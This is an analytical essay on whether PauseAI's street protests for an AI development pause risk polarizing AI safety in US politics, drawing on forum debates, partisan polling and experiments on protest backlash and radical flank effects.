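# Does street protest for an AI pause risk polarizing AI safety?

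## The objection and the first replies

PauseAI is a campaign network that holds street protests and lobbies for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its supporters think such systems could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Many people in the AI safety community, a loose group of researchers, policy workers and forum writers focused on catastrophic risks from AI, share that worry but doubt that protest is wise. They fear that it will lead people to associate AI risk with one political party, or with a subculture that few take seriously, and that governments will then do less about it. Defenders of protest reply that AI will become a political fight whether or not they protest. The two sides first developed these arguments in 2023, mostly on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, where supporters of effective altruism discuss how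 to do the most good.

### From an open letter to the street

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Two months later Joep Meindertsma put a job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) traces the group's name to the letter. PauseAI goes further than the letter by demanding an international pause of no fixed length, in which nobody would train systems more powerful than today's until their developers could show them to be safe. PauseAI US, a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, campaigns for the same pause in the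 United States.

PauseAI held its first protest on 23 May 2023, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI (2023) chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and called on governments, especially the European Union's, to hold a summit on AI risk and to pause development. In *Rag-tag group*, a report for Politico, Volpicelli (2023) counted five protesters. One held a placard saying that a 10 percent risk of extinction was not acceptable.

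On 21 October 2023 the organizers held a larger protest, with events in about seven countries. PauseAI (2023) announced eight countries in its press release, including protests in San Francisco, Ottawa, Jerusalem and Melbourne, while Elmore (2023), in *TOMORROW*, gave seven locations in six countries on the eve of the event. The protests were aimed at the politicians about to meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, confirmed afterwards that they had gone ahead.

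Protest did not come naturally to the people the protesters hoped to recruit. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says the AI safety movement had mostly played an "inside game", in which its members took jobs in AI companies and government and tried to change them from within. The outside game is to put public pressure on those institutions. Elmore attributed the preference for the inside game partly to history. Before ChatGPT, most people dismissed AI risk as science fiction, so the movement had no public to appeal to and only the inside game was available. Elmore also thought the community's technical tastes contributed to the preference.

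Temperament is another reason that people who agree about the danger, and even about the remedy, can disagree about protest. *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, arranged by the forum user jacobjacob, is a conversation between Elmore and Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had gone to a protest outside Meta's San Francisco building in September 2023. Miles's sign read "Careful Now" because little else was both short enough for a sign and something Miles could fully endorse. Miles said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy while seeing at least a 20 percent chance that it would make things worse. By the middle of the conversation, Miles accepted that a pause would be better than no pause, but remained unconvinced that *advocating* one would leave the world better off. Elmore mentioned an organizer of the October protest who held the opposite view, unsure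 about a pause but more confident that calling for one was good.

### What "politicizing" AI could mean

People who raise the objection tend to use "politicized" and "polarized" interchangeably, which hides some of the disagreement. An issue is politicized when it becomes openly contested in politics, whether or not the sides match the parties. In 2024, California's Democrats fought one another over SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. Scott Wiener wrote it, Nancy Pelosi opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Partisan polarization means that supporters of different parties take opposed positions, as American Democrats and Republicans do on climate change. A cause can also have a fringe image, meaning that the public associates it with an odd or extreme subculture, even if the parties don't differ on it. PauseAI faced this problem at its first protest, when the headline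 of Volpicelli's report called the Brussels protesters a "rag-tag group" and the line beneath it called them "doomsayers".

These outcomes do different damage. A partisan cause has the support of a party that may one day hold power, which a fringe cause lacks.

### The objection step by step

Put as an argument, the case against protest has four premises:

1. AI risk is not yet a partisan issue.
2. Protest for a pause makes it partisan, or gives it a fringe image.
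3. Partisanship or a fringe image then blocks the policies that would reduce the risk.
4. This loss outweighs whatever protest gains.

The objection needs all four, and in 2023 hardly anyone set them out together. They turned up piecemeal, often in reply to somebody's plan.

One such plan came from a software engineer in Portland, Oregon, who asked LessWrong readers in spring 2023 to help with a week-long picket outside OpenAI's headquarters. Readers disliked it intensely. Some objected to the planning, which was thin. Others said that protest sets up an "us" and a "them", and that OpenAI's staff, if outsiders forced them to be for or against AI development, would be for it and would cooperate less on safety. One reader came close to stating the first premise outright: left and right were both frightened of AI for much the same reason, in different vocabularies, and that made it unusually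 important not to polarize them. (How evenly the parties share that fear is a matter for the polls.)

A parallel thread on the EA Forum, *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, opened with a bolder proposal to adopt the climate movement's tactics, from pickets and slow marches to occupying AI companies' offices and sabotaging their computing infrastructure. A skeptical commenter replied that OpenAI's engineers might turn hostile to safety work, the issue might polarize, the public might get an inaccurate picture of the problem or associate it with Terminators and killer robots, and AI alignment as a field might look crazy. Only one of these risks is polarization. The rest concern a fringe image or the goodwill of engineers, whose hostility would make it harder to influence AI companies from within even if voters never noticed. At this stage, the objection was at least as much about embarrassment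 and lost access as about partisan division.

The commenter also raised a problem known in the thread as the unilateralist's curse. When many people each judge whether a risky act is worth doing, and any of them can do it alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Suppose fifty people independently consider a protest that would do harm, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, even though none of them is reckless. The commenter recommended consulting more people, thinking longer and listening to the arguments against.

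This is a sound warning to a lone organizer but a limited case against protest. The curse is a reason to distrust the judgment of whoever acts first, but it doesn't show whether the act is harmful, and the calculation assumes harm from the start. It also assumes that the fifty judge independently. Readers of one forum, most of whom learned to seek influence from the inside, probably share blind spots. If so, a large majority against picketing is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

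The same commenter was less bothered by protest against fossil fuels and gave three reasons for treating AI differently. Experts and elites broadly agreed that more carbon dioxide is bad, but they had no such agreement about extinction from AI. Climate protest was already so common that one more was unlikely to change how people saw the cause, whereas the first AI protests might. A clumsy climate policy usually still cuts emissions somewhat, while a clumsy AI policy might not help at all. The proposal's author replied, I think fairly, that this last point was an argument for competent policy, not for having no policy.

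In October 2023 Joseph Miller, who now runs PauseAI UK, listed the open questions in *The International PauseAI Protest*, a post that also advertised the coming protest. Miller separated the merits of a pause from the merits of asking for one. Demanding a pause might push companies to try harder on safety even if a pause would be a mistake, or make them hostile to the whole subject even if a pause would be right. Miller also asked whether protests could make AI a partisan or culture-war issue, whether this was "inevitably going to happen anyway", and whether polarization leads to stagnation in policy. Other questions were whether protesters might use up political capital that others had built inside laboratories and governments, and whether a movement consisting mostly of effective altruists might use up effective altruism's political capital too, even if it did not call itself effective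 altruist.

Miller answered almost none of this, and the question about stagnation deserves more attention than it got. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster, so a bill that only one party supports usually fails there. A state legislature controlled by one party doesn't face this obstacle. Partisan polarization therefore threatens federal legislation much more than state legislation, while a fringe image hurts a bill in both places.

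Elmore claimed that protest would bring large gains. Pressure from voters would help legislators resist the industry's lobbyists. Outside groups that test AI models would worry less about companies cutting off their access. A demand for a full pause would also make milder rules look moderate. This is called a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups increase support for its moderate ones. Miller's list includes the opposite possibility, that protest makes a pause look like the policy of extreme radicals. Neither writer estimated the size of these effects, so whether to accept the fourth premise remained a matter of temperament. Researchers have measured in other movements whether peaceful protest lowers support for the cause.

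### Would AI become political anyway?

The fullest exchange on politicization took place in September 2023, during the EA Forum's debate week on pausing AI. Elmore argued for taking the case to the public and named politicization as the biggest downside. In Elmore's nightmare scenario, Donald Trump announces that he wants to "Pause AI". Overnight the phrase becomes a sign of loyalty to him, and anyone who wants to regulate AI looks like a Trump supporter. Pausing now seems unsavory to Trump's opponents, so they start to identify with accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster. Politicians stop discussing the question and signal to their bases.

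Elmore described the danger vividly but answered it in only a few sentences. Elmore argued that any cause seeking public attention runs this risk, that campaigners can do little to avoid it, and that AI will become political whether or not the safety community takes part. Many of the community's positions, Elmore added, already mark their holders as members of the "grey tribe", a nickname for tech-minded people who fit neither the liberal nor the conservative camp. The only precaution Elmore suggested was a broad coalition, which would make the movement harder to pigeonhole.

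A commenter thanked Elmore for the essay but called its treatment of politicization cursory. Politicization is probably a matter of degree, the commenter wrote, so making it even slightly less intense would be worthwhile. It can also take many forms, some of which leave policymakers far more room for sane discussion than others. The commenter was pleasantly surprised by how the politics of AI was going and felt protective of it: Congress sounded bipartisan and sensible, Ursula von der Leyen had spoken of extinction risk before the European Parliament, and Britain was preparing its summit. The commenter thought it better to encourage all this than to add to the adversarial noise, and asked whether Microsoft's executives would still have signed the 2023 extinction statement if the protests had started half a year earlier. That one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety in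 May 2023, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The timing of the statement gives a small part of the answer. It appeared on 30 May 2023, a week after PauseAI protested outside Microsoft's office in Brussels, and two senior Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, signed it. The protest did not deter them, but it consisted of only five people with placards, and both executives may have signed before it took place. It is unknown whether a large, angry campaign would have deterred them.

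The commenter's general point is stronger than the example. The case against protest depends on how much more harm a political split would do to AI policy with protest than without it. Even if a split is certain, that difference could be anything. Protest might bring the split forward. If the parties would have divided in 2028 but instead divide in 2026, to take invented dates, they lose a two-year Congress in which they could have voted for the same bill. Protest might also deepen the split. Legislators can work across a partisan gap of five points (the share of Democrats giving an answer in a poll minus the share of Republicans), but will struggle across one of fifty. Or it might change what the parties disagree about. Parties that accept the danger and argue over who should regulate are in a much better position than parties that argue over whether the danger exists.

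The reply that polarization will happen anyway defends protest only if protest has little effect on when the split comes, how deep it is and what form it takes. That is easy to believe of the tiny protests of 2023. It is an awkward defense for a movement that hopes to grow, because a campaign too weak to affect how the country divides over AI is probably too weak to win a pause.

Elmore made a better reply elsewhere in the same essay. Elmore argued that if the safety community stays quiet, the public will still hear about AI from the industry and from politicians with their own uses for the issue, and people who care less about safety will shape the politics. Elmore also warned that by the time more people supported a pause, the issue might be too politicized to win one. On this view, protest is a way to influence how the issue divides people, or to get something done before it does. This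 is a serious argument, but it is in tension with the claim that campaigners can do little about politicization, because if early advocates can improve the political fight, careless ones can also make it worse. Miller's list includes the related question of how valuable it is to be the founder of a protest movement that is bound to arise.

Elmore seems to have accepted this when the discussion turned to tone. Another commenter urged considerate campaigning over confrontation, and Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first, saying that so few people had tried the outside game on AI that even the blandest advocacy would move the debate. Elmore ruled out violence but not nonviolent hostility later on, because it sometimes works where nothing else does.

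In the Trump scenario, the damage comes from a party cue, a signal from a party's leader about what supporters should think, and no protester does anything wrong. A president could do the same to "AI safety" or "responsible AI". The protesters contribute a two-word slogan that is easy to remember and therefore easy to take over.

### The case for keeping AI quiet

In 2026, a LessWrong commenter accepted that AI would become partisan but drew the opposite lesson from Elmore's. The commenter expected the split by 2028 if AI kept improving, and attributed it to salience, the weight voters give an issue compared with others. The commenter argued that as AI matters more to voters, American politics will divide over it by party, because the country has two parties and no coalition governments, primaries shape who stands for office, and social issues move Americans more than economic ones. On this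 view, the safety community's choices had little to do with the split, and the sensible course is to delay the point at which voters care about AI and meanwhile pass safety bills through the "Secret Congress", a nickname for bipartisan lawmaking that gets little public attention.

This objection counts more heavily against protest than anything in the 2023 threads. The earlier critics worried about protest that looked strange or hostile, and a polite, well-run march could partly reassure them. If the problem is salience itself, a polite march is just as harmful, and does more harm the more attention it draws. The same applies to books, films and public warnings from scientists.

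The rule that high salience makes any American issue partisan is too strong. In March 2020, while the whole country was watching the pandemic, the Senate passed the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2 trillion, by 96 votes to 0. The parties later divided bitterly over masks and vaccines, which fits the commenter's forecast, but only after public attention had produced a very large law. Low salience also has drawbacks, because when voters are not watching, legislators hear mostly from lobbyists, and the AI industry can afford plenty of them.

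It is also unclear whether the safety community could delay polarization by avoiding street protest. By Elmore's account, the launch of ChatGPT made AI risk a subject of ordinary conversation before PauseAI existed. If the community's choices affect polarization as little as the commenter believes, they may also have little effect on salience, in which case avoiding protest would gain very little time.

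## Is concern about AI spread evenly across the US parties?

The case against protest assumes that AI risk is not yet a partisan issue. Polls that find Democrats and Republicans about equally worried support this assumption, though some people cite them in defense of protest. The polls help that defense only if the agreement between the parties is firm enough to survive a protest movement.

In 2024, PauseAI's *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* gave only overall figures, such as the 50 percent of Americans who supported a pause in one survey. Elmore's 2023 essay also gave only overall figures. The party breakdowns came from forum users. Odd anon, a commenter on the EA Forum, cited two polls in which Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, and predicted that if the issue did polarize, the right would probably become the pro-safety side. Odd anon expected this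 to be a problem because, in their view, the left controls academia, the media and big technology companies.

### Worry leaned Republican in 2023

The first of Odd anon's polls came from Monmouth University, which telephoned 805 adults in January 2023 and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Among Democrats 21 percent were "very worried", against 31 percent of Republicans. That is a partisan gap of −10 points, with the minus sign showing a Republican lead. Another 31 percent of each party were "somewhat worried". The second poll was by Reuters and Ipsos, who asked 4,415 people online in May 2023 whether the uncontrollable effects of AI could put humankind's future at risk. Here 60 percent of Biden voters and 70 percent of Trump voters agreed, which is again a gap of −10. (The samples and dates are from AI Impacts'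 *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that its compilers kept updating into 2024.)

The parties were closest in a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors caution on AI. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) reported that 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans saw AI as a possible threat to human existence. These shares include people with only mild worries. Among all voters, the share was 76 percent, of which 33 points came from those who were "somewhat" concerned.

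None of these gaps is precise. If about 250 of Monmouth's respondents belonged to each party, the margin of error on the difference between them was at least 7 points. But two polls with different methods both put Republicans 10 points ahead, and the Pew Research Center found a similar gap. Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2023, 46 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans said they were more concerned, a gap of −13.

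### By late 2026 it leaned Democratic

That lead was gone by June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Over two years, the share had risen 5 points among Democrats and fallen 9 among Republicans, turning a 13-point Republican lead into a 1-point Democratic one.

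Most other recent polls have found Democrats more worried than Republicans. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues asked a national sample whether AI would threaten the future of humanity (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether AI made them more excited or more concerned (*AI Toplines*, 2026). University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers asked about AI's risks to society. YouGov (2026) asked in May and again in July whether AI was moving too fast. In late September, AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, also asked 2,140 adults about AI's pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives the party split on how serious the risks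 are.

| Answer | Source | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will threaten humanity's future | Eichen and colleagues | April 2025 | 60% | 53% | +7 |
| AI is moving too fast | YouGov | May 2026 | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| Somewhat or mostly concerned | AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 61% | 52% | +9 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison | July 2026 | 85% | 84% | +1 |
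| AI is moving too fast | YouGov | July 2026 | 68% | 56% | +12 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AI is moving too fast | Labow | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | +22 |

The size of the gap between the parties depends heavily on which level of concern the pollster counts. The Wisconsin researchers called AI "relatively nonpartisan", but they counted everyone who saw at least some risk. More than four in five people in each party did, which left little room for a gap. YouGov's September figure counts only people who thought the risks "very serious", and the parties are far apart on that measure. So in 2026 Americans of both parties think AI is risky, but Democrats are much more likely to think the risks are very serious. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be "very worried".

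The gap on the three questions about speed went from 9 to 12 to 22 points in under five months, but the polls are not comparable enough to treat this as a trend. Almost everyone picked an answer in YouGov's May poll, while about a tenth of respondents did not in July, and the September figure comes from a different pollster.

Still, events in September could have widened the gap. Leaders of the main AI companies called for a slowdown, and Trump opposed one, arguing that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). He also raged online against "doomers" that week (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). This is a party cue of the kind Elmore feared, though Trump's was against a slowdown.

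Republican voters do not seem to have followed him, at least at first. The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast was 56 percent in July and 54 percent in late September, while the Democratic share rose from 68 to 76 percent. If the two polls are comparable at all, most of the change was among Democrats. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September that names no sponsor, found that 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were unsure. It also found that 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI, compared with 80 percent of Democrats.

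Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI. Rothschild reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42 percent of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of adults trusted neither.

The parties may be dividing faster over AI companies than over the danger of AI. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. For Anthropic, which had quarreled with the Trump administration, the difference was 1 point. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans were the most trusting political group on AI, but their trust had fallen from 41 to 35 percent in a year, the largest drop of any group.

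### Support for regulation and for a pause

In 2023, Republicans worried more about AI, but Democrats were somewhat more supportive of regulating it. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 adults that April and found that Democrats were more favorable than Republicans to a federal agency for AI like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs. In a YouGov poll for the Economist a month later, 79 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans wanted AI regulated at least somewhat, according to Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, a digest of polls.

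A pause did not divide people in the same way. Rethink Priorities told respondents that some technology leaders had called for a pause on certain AI research and that others disagreed. It estimated that 51 percent of adults would support a pause and 25 percent would oppose it, and found no difference by political identity. The researchers suggested that people might have pictured companies pausing voluntarily, in which case their answers would not measure attitudes to government. In YouGov's polls that spring, support for a six-month pause varied with the wording. It was 69 percent among people who had just read a message in favor of a pause, and 58 percent a week later in a poll with modified questions.

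The crossover has since disappeared, because worry has shifted toward Democrats, who still support regulation more than Republicans do. Eichen and colleagues found that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation in April 2025, a gap of 12 points. They describe the parties as "of one mind", partly because party identity had no significant effect once they controlled for other characteristics, including ideology. But most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, so controlling for ideology removes much of the partisan difference, and the raw gap is the better guide to how the parties would divide.

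Other polls differ on the size of the gap. In April 2025, 83 percent of Democrats but only 57 percent of Republicans told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, a gap of 26 points. Less than a year later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 citizens a similar question and found almost no gap, although the parties were 65 to 76 points apart on most other issues, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. Even the gap Quinnipiac found is much smaller than the gaps on those issues.

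The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is the most useful here, because it put many proposals to the same voters.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government safety testing of AI models, described as already under way | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| A formal safety review that White House officials are considering | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | 84% | 83% | +1 |
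| Mandatory guardrails, rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | +5 |
| Formal safety review, rather than light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | +12 |
| A ban on more powerful systems, rather than no regulation | 73% | 56% | +17 |
| A ban on more powerful systems, rather than guardrails | 26% | 18% | +8 |

The poll's stated margin of error is 4.2 points. Each party made up about a third of the sample, so the margin on a gap between them is roughly 10 points, and only the two largest gaps clearly exceed it. The institute's stake in the result matters less for the gaps than for the totals, because a slanted question that raises support equally in both parties leaves the gap unchanged. But such a question can also push support in both parties so close to 100 percent that it hides a real difference, which may have happened with the question on smarter-than-human AI. Voters could only agree, disagree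 or say they were unsure, and the institute offered no counterargument.

Republicans were more favorable than Democrats when the question described something the Trump administration was doing or considering, and less favorable when it described regulation in general. Other pollsters have seen the same reaction to who holds office. Pew Research Center found in March 2025 that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and its *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) notes that this reversed the earlier pattern. Some of the apparent partisan gap on AI therefore reflects people's views of the president.

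Worry about AI is more widespread than support for the protesters' demand. The ban in the table is close to what PauseAI demands, and majorities of both parties preferred it to no regulation. But it also produced the table's widest gap between the parties, and when the alternative was guardrails, about two-thirds of each party chose guardrails.

### What the polls cannot show about protest

Even if concern were split evenly between the parties, that would only describe opinion before a large protest movement had acted on it. In 2023 that opinion was shallow. Fewer than 1 percent of Americans named AI as the most important problem, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), and Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 percent worried little or not at all in daily life about its effects. People who have hardly thought about an issue can change their minds quickly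 once their party's leaders take a side. By June 2023, more than four in ten Republicans thought the United States was giving Ukraine too much aid. This weakens one forum commenter's argument that AI could stay bipartisan, which cited support for Ukraine as a precedent.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, found something similar among legislators. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022, with a response rate of about 2 percent, and studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They conclude that cooperation was easy early on, partly because there was no established party line. It became harder as lobbyists organized, as AI became linked to subjects already associated with one party, and as legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. A pause is among the strongest measures proposed, so it is unlikely to benefit much from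 the early goodwill.

Evidence that protest polarizes the parties would have to show them moving apart after protests, and moving further apart among people who had seen or heard of the protests. Between 2023 and 2025, while PauseAI was holding its first protests, the gap between the parties in Pew's surveys shrank from 13 points to 1. This is mildly reassuring, but few Americans can have noticed protests that small, so it is weak evidence about large ones. The wider gaps of September 2026 are equally weak evidence against protest, because the president and the heads of the AI companies were arguing in public about a slowdown at the time.

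An experiment could separate these causes. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments on a hypothetical trade agreement, randomly varying which party favored it. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party backed it. The second result matters for a pause because it means one party's endorsement can reduce support for a policy in the other party.

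One experiment has come close to running this test for AI. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, randomly gave some of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy a statement by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and the economy. A pessimistic statement raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Opinions did not spread further apart. Each statement had more effect on people who had started out with the opposite view of the technology, and fewer people backed the petitions at either extreme. This is the best evidence that political argument about AI need not polarize people, but the politician had no party and the statements concerned jobs and wages, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a known leader takes a side on a pause.

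Toscano and Stone (2026) did name parties in their survey for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They described to each of about 6,200 Americans a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI. Democratic and Republican voters both said they would be more likely to support their own party's candidate if that candidate wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children. This suggests that a Republican politician can favor regulation without losing Republican voters. Toscano and Stone's employer, the Institute for Family Studies, campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws. Their survey tested how a position changes voters' view of a candidate, so it does not measure party cues, which change voters' view of a position.

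*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment in which Americans read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. The researchers measured support for an immediate, temporary ban on developing and using powerful AI. Among 1,477 participants who rated Republicans far more favorably than Democrats, 41 percent supported the ban. But the experiment varied which party had misused AI, not which party wanted to stop it. A direct test of whether protest polarizes people would show some participants a protest for a pause and compare how much support changed among Democrats and Republicans.

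## Does peaceful protest turn people against a cause?

PauseAI claims in its *FAQ* that there is "no evidence" of a backfire effect unless a protest is violent, and adds that its own protests are peaceful. A protest backfires when it lowers support for its cause. It can make the protesters unpopular without backfiring, because people can dislike a group and still agree with it. Many studies of protest measure only support for the cause or only opinions of the protesters.

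### Complaints about PauseAI's image

In a 2024 EA Forum thread of criticisms of PauseAI, one critic accused the group of copying the climate movement without understanding why its tactics worked. The critic argued that climate protesters could point to a scientific consensus, but that people who blockaded an AI company's office while talking about extinction would look like caricature doomsayers to passersby. Another critic complained of "juvenile stunts" that made AI safety advocates look less serious, and recalled protesters calling the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic evil. When someone asked for evidence, the second critic shared a video of protesters chanting that the AI companies "suck" and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were "reckless". The critic admitted misremembering "evil" but stood by the general complaint.

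A defender replied that "reckless" was tame for a protest, since the first result of their web search for "protest" showed signs accusing a university of funding genocide. That is a fair point about how protests usually sound, but it doesn't show what a passer-by who has never heard of AI risk would think of the chant, and nobody in the thread had data on that.

The same gap came up later on LessWrong, when Elmore called the fear of backfire "baseless". A critic replied that many people instinctively associate protests with riots, vandalism and cranks, that a protest against a technology might remind them of the Unabomber, and that AI companies would gladly encourage the comparison. The critic thought Elmore should have searched the research literature, run polls or watched how bystanders reacted. Elmore answered that there was no good dataset, that historical cases have too many uncontrolled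 variables to establish causes, and that Elmore's model of social change was sound enough to act on.

The critic made the stronger argument in this exchange. If history can't settle the question, a simple test is worth running. Another commenter suggested putting on a PauseAI T-shirt, handing out flyers in a busy place and keeping a tally of responses. They predicted that most people would dislike AI and that between a quarter and a half would be open to the idea of catastrophic risk. The tally would be useful, but it would cover only people who stop to talk, and most people see a protest from across the street or in a news report.

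### Hostile but peaceful

The commenter who had urged Elmore in 2023 to campaign considerately thought that tone mattered even when nobody broke the law. The commenter argued that outside pressure can be friendly or hostile, and pointed to Martin Luther King, who condemned racism plainly while speaking of brotherhood with the people who practiced it. In the commenter's view, hostility makes everyone reason worse, can escalate, and is hard to undo, since a considerate movement can become confrontational more easily than the reverse. The commenter guessed that PETA, an animal rights group famous for provocation, had done more harm than good.

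Elmore disagreed about PETA. In Elmore's view, people think they hate the group while moving toward its positions, then forget they ever thought differently, and moderate groups get the credit. But in the dialogue arranged by jacobjacob, Elmore said that people should rule out violence on principle because it is always tempting to justify, and that it would backfire anyway.

The commenter cited an experiment by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2018), *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, to support the case for a friendly tone. They gave 800 people online a scenario modeled on clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. When the anti-racists used violence, participants saw them as less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less. According to Stanford News (2018), the violence could also raise support for the white nationalists, whose own violence changed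 nothing because participants already thought them extremely unreasonable. These are average effects across a politically diverse sample, so they don't show whether violence would polarize the parties.

The commenter inferred that peaceful but hostile protest might also look unreasonable, especially from a movement that already seems a bit fringe. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test this because it varied violence and not tone. The right test, as the commenter proposed, is to show some people a confrontational pause protest and others a considerate one, and compare how their views change.

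### Where PauseAI's claim fails

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) comes closest to refuting the FAQ. Its six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, covered movements including animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. The paper defines extreme protest as protest that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, which includes blocking a highway as well as vandalism. Participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the movement's central cause, largely regardless of their ideology. They judged the tactics immoral, felt less connected to the movement and so stopped identifying with it. Two later experiments on climate protest, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate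 protests* (2025), also found a loss of sympathy for disruptive activists.

So there is evidence that protest can backfire even when it injures nobody, and PauseAI's claim is wrong as written. The claim is more defensible if "peaceful" means lawful and orderly. According to Transformer, PauseAI does not let its members do anything illegal, and none of these experiments found that an orderly march lowers support for a cause.

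However, the experiments were not really designed to detect a backlash against peaceful protest. Researchers typically use moderate protest as the baseline for measuring the damage done by extreme protest. To learn whether an orderly march backfires, they would have to compare people who saw one with people who saw no protest at all, because a march could do less harm to a cause than a roadblock and still leave it with less support than no protest would.

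Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, raises a different objection, which favors disruption. In an experiment, every participant sees a protest, whether moderate or extreme, but in real life extreme protests get far more coverage. Even if an extreme protest leaves each viewer with a worse impression, many more people hear about the issue. But if each viewer becomes less supportive, a larger audience means a larger total loss of support. Ozden's argument therefore works only if hearing about a neglected issue does enough good to outweigh the bad impression. That might be true of AI risk, since fewer people have a settled view of it than of abortion.

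### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

A protest group that looks fringe could still help its cause. On LessWrong, one of PauseAI's defenders recalled seeing the climate group Extinction Rebellion and thinking that its aims were right but its methods were wrong. People who react this way may join a more moderate group. Anton Leicht, a writer quoted in Transformer, expects the opposite effect, that a popular campaign would tie respectable AI safety organizations to "perceived crackpot protesters".

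*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first had either a moderate or a radical goal, and used either moderate or radical tactics. The second was moderate, and every participant read the same description of it. In the experiment on animal rights, the radical goal was to end all human use of animals, and the radical tactics included blocking traffic, dousing meat trucks with blood and sometimes advocating violence.

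When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the second rose from 5.01 to 5.25. In the climate experiment, which used a different scale, it rose from 69.3 to 73.2. Both increases are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The first group lost more support than the second gained, with a drop of about half a standard deviation in the animal rights experiment. Participants' party made no difference to the main findings in that experiment, so the effect did not widen the partisan gap.

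This supports PauseAI less than it seems to. Elmore hoped that the *demand* for a full pause would make milder rules look moderate. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, but a radical goal had no clear effect on it. PauseAI has an ambitious goal but uses lawful tactics, so it can expect little of this benefit. A radical goal also lowered support for the group that held it by more than a standard deviation. PauseAI would probably lose less support than that, because a pause is far more popular than an end to eating meat.

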